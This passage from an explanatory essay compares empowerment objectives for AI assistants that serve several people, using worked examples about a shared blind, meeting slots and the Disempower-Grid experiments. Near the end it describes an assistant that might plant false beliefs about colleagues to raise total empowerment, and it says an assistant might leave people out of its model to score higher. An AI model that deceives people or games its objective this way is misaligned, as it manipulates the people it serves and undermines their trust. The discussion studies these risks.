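| 0.75 | 1.34 bits | 0.83 bits | 2.173 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 bits | 1.09 bits | 2.175 | 0.087 |

Equal sharing now gives the highest P at ξ = 1, and even a slightly higher plain sum. Each additional quarter of the mornings adds about 0.25 bits to a person's power, whether they already had none or three-quarters, so concentrating control in one person has no advantage. Ben has 0.58 bits even when the assistant ignores him, because he still gets the position he wants half the time.

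Most of the difference between the two tables therefore comes from the measure rather than the weighting. An assistant that maximizes P on effective empowerment at ξ = 1 would leave Ben with no control over the blind. One that adds up individual power without inequality aversion would share control equally, though that option scores only slightly higher than the alternatives.

### What can be divided and what cannot

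Maximizing summed empowerment sometimes spreads control evenly instead of concentrating it. Suppose Ana and Ben need to divide 16 meeting slots, and each will use one of the slots they receive. A person with m slots has log2 m bits of empowerment. An 8–8 split gives them three bits each, or six in total. A 12–4 split gives a total of 5.58, and a 15–1 split gives 3.91. An assistant that maximizes the sum would choose the equal split, because an extra slot adds fewer bits for someone who already has many.

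Heitzig and Potham make a general claim about how an assistant that maximizes the inequality-averse total P would split a resource. Let f(m) be the bits of power that a person gets from an amount m of the resource. The assistant will generally prefer an equal split if f is a straight line, flattens out, or bends upwards only mildly. It will prefer an unequal split, or give everything to one person, only if f bends upwards so strongly that the curve 2^(−ξf(m)) is no longer convex (bending upwards throughout). They argue for this without a formal proof, but it follows from the formula, because a sum of identical convex terms is smallest when a fixed amount of the resource is shared equally.

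The paper's example of a straight-line trade-off is money that a person can spend to pay others to make independent choices for them. If each unit of money buys one bit and there are four units to divide, then at ξ = 1, P is 1 when Ana and Ben get two each and −0.09 when one of them gets all four.

The exception covers resources that are useless in small amounts. Suppose a cupboard has two locks with different keys, and Ana and Ben can't meet to open it together. If each has one key, neither can open the cupboard. If Ana has both, she gains one bit of empowerment and Ben loses nothing he could have used. An assistant that maximizes P will give both keys to one person however large ξ is. The hidden lottery over the blind is a milder case when measured in mutual information. Its upward bend favours one person at low ξ, but a ξ above 5.1 outweighs it. In an earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham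 write that a larger ξ makes the split more equal.

### Why the total takes this form

Heitzig and Potham didn't choose the formula for P directly. They wrote down nine conditions on how a total should respond to people's individual power and showed that the conditions leave only this form, apart from ξ and the unit:

- The total depends only on people's individual power, ignores who has which amount, and goes up whenever anyone's power goes up. These are three of the nine.
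- If somebody has the same power in two situations, their power doesn't affect which of the two scores higher.
- Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. Heitzig and Potham call this "disempowerment focus".
- Delaying everyone's goals equally never changes which of two situations scores higher.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, provided that the first doesn't end up below the second.
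- For some losses to one person, no gain to an equally powerful person is enough to make up.
- When there is only one person, their powers in two unrelated environments add up.

The proof works by elimination. The conditions down to disempowerment focus imply that the total must depend on a sum Σ f(I_i), with the same function f for everyone. Delaying all goals equally takes the same number of bits from everyone, and only three kinds of function keep every comparison the same after such a shift: a straight line, which gives the plain sum, an exponential that grows without limit, and an exponential that levels off. Heitzig and Potham then use either inequality aversion or the limit on trade-offs to rule out the first two, which leaves f(I) = −2^(−ξI). The logarithm outside the sum comes from the condition about a single person.

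However, disempowerment focus already excludes the other two functions. Under a plain sum, a newcomer with unlimited power would make the total infinite no matter what happened to everyone else. So a critic who thinks the formula gives too much weight to inequality can't just drop the condition on inequality and the limit on trade-offs. They must also reject either disempowerment focus or one of the conditions that seem merely technical.

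### How far one person's loss can be offset

The parameter ξ sets how many people's gains it takes to outweigh one person's loss. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham prove that if

$$k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

then no gain to k other people who have one bit each can offset one person's fall from one bit to zero, which is the loss of their last two-way choice. Before the change, the person and the k others contribute k + 1 terms of 2^(−ξ), which add up to at most 1. Afterwards the person who lost their choice contributes a whole 1 alone, so the sum is higher and P is lower, even if the others have become almost all-powerful.

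The guarantee protects one person's last choice against gains to one other person at ξ = 1, three at ξ = 2, and seven at ξ = 3. It fails if more people stand to gain. For example, with ξ = 1 and two others who have one bit each, P goes up if the assistant takes away the first person's last choice and raises the other two above two bits each. Protecting one colleague against gains to ten others requires ξ of about 3.5. Because the guarantee depends on how many people stand to gain, it is weaker than a right in the usual sense, and the designer needs to know the size of the group before choosing ξ.

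Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in the earlier paper because it is enough to protect a person's last two-way choice against any gain to one other person. They connect this with the idea of minimal individual rights, under which everyone keeps control over some small set of matters, however much others would benefit.

Losses are easier to offset when they fall on people with more options. With ξ = 1 and many options, they calculate that taking one option from a person who has k can be made up by giving two to somebody else who has k, or five to somebody who has 2k. For example, if the assistant takes one of a colleague's 20 slots, it can raise the total by giving two more to another colleague with 20, or five more to a manager with 40.

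### A rota and a monopoly can score the same

People often settle this kind of conflict by taking turns. Suppose Ana and Ben decide on alternate mornings, and each morning's score counts only goals for that morning. On Ana's day she has 1.58 bits of individual power and Ben has 0.58, and on Ben's day the figures are reversed. At ξ = 1, P is 0 every day, whether they alternate or Ana decides every morning for a year, because P doesn't depend on who has which amount. Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective combines the values of P at each moment over time, so it scores the rota and the monopoly equally.

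An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes an alternative that combines each person's power across their lifetime before combining the results across people. Over two mornings, with ξ = 2 and the other settings at 1, the rota scores −1 and the monopoly −1.15, so an assistant would choose the rota. At ξ = 1 they still tie. Heitzig and Potham kept the original order, which combines across people first, mostly for practical reasons. It measures people's current power and can serve as a reward for a learning algorithm. They note that this order is more common in applied welfare economics, while the reverse is more popular in welfare philosophy. Combining across lifetimes first seems better for people who share a home or an office for years, because the complaint against a monopoly is that the same person loses every time.

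### Where the summed objective came from

Yang and colleagues credit the summed objective to work on teams of software agents, but that work, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), defines a different objective. Agents that train together tend to learn what their partners usually do and act on that expectation, so they fail when a partner changes. To make agents react to their partners, the paper adds a bonus for transfer empowerment, which it defines as the most information that one agent's action could carry about another agent's next action.

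Computing that for every pair gets expensive as the team grows, so van der Heiden and colleagues introduced a cheaper stand-in that they called joint empowerment:

$$\mathcal E^{J}(s_t)=\max_{\omega}\, I(S_{t+1};\,\mathbf a_t\mid s_t)$$

The bold a stands for the actions of all agents together, and ω for a joint pattern of behaviour. Joint empowerment is the control the whole team would have if it acted as one, and it's never lower than any single member's empowerment. It isn't a sum of individual figures, and it doesn't show who within the team has the control. In the blind example, joint empowerment is one bit at every p, even if the assistant never listens to Ben, because Ana and Ben could always agree on a position and ask for it together.

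In their tests this gap did no harm, since all the agents shared one reward. In one test, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. MADDPG, a standard training method that lets agents learn from what all of them see, had a 53.3% collision rate and an 80.5% success rate. Adding a joint empowerment bonus to the reward cut collisions to 13.3% and raised successes to 95.9%. With the pairwise version, the rates were 43.3% and 89.9%. In another test, three simulated cars on a road with junctions collided less than half as often with the bonus as without it. Van der Heiden and colleagues say the agents learned to give each other space because joint empowerment is low wherever agents have little room to manoeuvre. They left human partners and competitive settings for future work.

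In a follow-up, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) replaced joint empowerment with the sum of transfer empowerment over all the agents, which they use as a bonus on the shared reward. This sum measures how strongly each agent responds to the others. In an office, it would reward an assistant for making each person's behaviour depend more on what their colleagues do, which is close to the opposite of giving people control. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't show whether a reaction is a good one, and they rely on the shared reward to select useful reactions. A manager and her colleagues have no shared reward that could do this.

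### Summed empowerment in Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues ran the test most directly relevant to assistants. They trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment, weighted equally. They used 110 layouts, apparently those from the paper's first version, where an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander 106 times.

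With the summed objective, the bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of those 106 layouts and showed no statistically significant change in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose and the user's reward fell, and both changes were significant.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with one layout in which the assistant no longer disempowered the bystander, but the user had clearly less empowerment and reward than with an assistant that served the user alone. Both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random. A buyer would have to choose between an assistant that serves them fully and one that helps them less but doesn't disempower a housemate. Yang and colleagues report the significance level of the user's loss of reward but not its size, so the experiment doesn't show how much help the buyer would give up.

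The percentages support only modest conclusions. If the layouts share the first version's single floor plan, the 52% figure mostly describes that hallway. Yang and colleagues also report one significance test for the layouts where the bystander gained and another for the rest. If they sorted the layouts by result before testing, the sorting partly explains any significant gain in the first group.

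The assistant didn't give one person all the control, as maximizing the sum would do for the window blind. This is probably because floor space, like meeting slots, can be divided between both people, and opening a passage adds more to the sum for someone who is trapped than for someone who already has room to move. An assistant that controls a single shared setting, such as a thermostat, might behave quite differently under the same objective.

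### Setting a floor

The fourth rule avoids weighing people against each other. The assistant maximizes E₁ subject to E_i ≥ b_i for everyone else, where b_i is person i's baseline. In the blind example, how often the assistant can follow Ana depends on the baselines and on whether people learn whom it followed. If the assistant serves Ana and must leave Ben at least 0.05 bits, it can follow her on about three mornings out of four. If each must have 0.3 bits, no secret lottery is enough, because even an equal one gives each only 0.19. If the assistant announces whom it followed, it can follow Ana on 70% of mornings and still give each at least 0.3 bits.

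In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham consider constraints of this kind and warn that the problem may have no solution. They suggest that an assistant could infer the goals of whomever it currently serves and help that person, as long as it takes only permissible actions. An action is permissible if the expected long-run total of human power is at least as high afterwards as it would be if human power stayed at its present level forever.

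That condition protects only the total, so individuals can still lose. Suppose two colleagues have 8 slots each, which makes P equal 2 at ξ = 1. If the assistant changes this to 16 and 6, P rises to 2.13, so the action is permissible even though one colleague loses two slots. A separate floor for each person would forbid it.

Setting a floor for each person creates its own problem, because someone has to choose the level. If each person's floor is what they have now, the rule protects the existing distribution. A manager who holds every good slot keeps them all, and a colleague's assistant can't take back even one without her consent. Choosing a reference policy raises the same difficulty, but a floor also constrains what the assistant does later. A fixed minimum, such as one free slot a day for everyone, doesn't lock in the present distribution, but it lets the assistant take everything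 above that minimum.

### Who counts, and for how much

Yang and colleagues criticize their own summed objective because there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. Weighting everyone equally is also a choice, and people may reasonably expect an assistant to care more about its buyer than about a visitor. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that accepts a lower reward for its user to protect a bystander might fit society's values better, but that whether it should do so depends on whose interests it is there to serve.

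The total P doesn't settle the matter either. It treats the manager and a passer-by alike, and someone still has to set ξ, which Heitzig and Potham call a normative parameter. They argue for their conditions instead of for any particular distribution, so a person who dislikes the outcome can say which condition they reject. But an assistant that serves only one person also reflects a choice of weights, with everyone else's set to zero.

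People the assistant doesn't know about are a harder case. Yang and colleagues point out that with several bystanders, the summed objective requires the assistant to know what actions each of them can take, which may be unrealistic. Individual power also requires a model of how each person would pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham reply that an assistant could derive possible goals from what language models have learned about people in general, without data on any particular individual. This works for ordinary needs, such as being able to leave a room, but less well for unusual ones, such as a wheelchair user's need for a corridor clear of chairs.

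The assistant also needs to know that the person exists. Every additional person with limited power lowers P. At ξ = 1, two people with eight options each give a P of 2, and a third such person lowers it to 1.42. An assistant that overlooks the third person therefore calculates a higher P. If it can affect who appears in its model, it has a reason to keep the list short. Heitzig and Potham treat the list of people as fixed and mention that questions about who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings, but the question of whom to include can also arise in an office with one visitor.

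P also barely reflects one person's power over another, because individual power averages over the goals that others might have. Suppose Ana holds the only key to Ben's door and would lock it under one in twenty of her possible goals. His capability to be outside falls only from 1 to 0.95, which barely affects P, yet he can go out only as long as she lets him. Heitzig and Potham say that they did not investigate one person's capability to influence another's power, and that someone should.

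### Levelling down

The total P falls whenever one person loses power and nobody gains any, so it avoids a common objection to equality as a goal, which is that it can justify making some people worse off without making anyone better off. But P can still rise when one person loses a lot of power and another gains a little. Suppose Ana has 1,024 options and Ben has two. At ξ = 1, P goes up slightly if the assistant gives Ben a third option and cuts Ana's to six. Ana loses 7.4 bits and Ben gains 0.58. Under the summed rule, the total would fall from 11 bits to 4.2.

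A lower ξ makes the trade less drastic. At ξ = 0.25, Ben's third option can justify cutting Ana's options to 227 but no further. But at that setting 2^ξ − 1 is only 0.19, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a person's last choice even when there is only one other person. Because ξ controls both how much the powerful can lose and how well the total protects the powerless, a designer can't adjust them separately.

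Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their conditions might seem extreme, especially the level of inequality aversion, and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. That defence works better for Ben's last choice than for the trade above, in which Ben already had a choice. They also expect an assistant that maximizes P to be especially reluctant to give one person the means to harm another, because P gives so much weight to people with little power. An assistant that serves one person would count those means as a gain.

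### What people believe about each other

An assistant that serves several people can also raise their total empowerment by changing what they believe. Heitzig and Potham warn that it might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when correct beliefs would make everyone less able to reach their goals. Suppose ten colleagues book spare rooms in case they need them, and each would release the spares if the others did too. The assistant tells each one that the others already do. They all release their spare rooms, everyone has more slots to choose from, and the statement becomes true. In other cases the belief stays false, for example when people share a resource only because they wrongly expect others to retaliate if they don't.

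One proposal is to penalize the assistant for the gap between what people believe about each other and what it predicts. Besides discouraging lies, this would give the assistant a reason to share its predictions. A large enough gain in P could still outweigh the penalty, so the assistant might still deceive people. It would also have to estimate what each person believes, and telling Ana what it predicts about Ben may reveal things Ben would rather keep private.

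Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that the manipulation is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases the total. But if a colleague gives up her spare rooms because of a lie, P reflects the slots she gains but not that she decided on false information.
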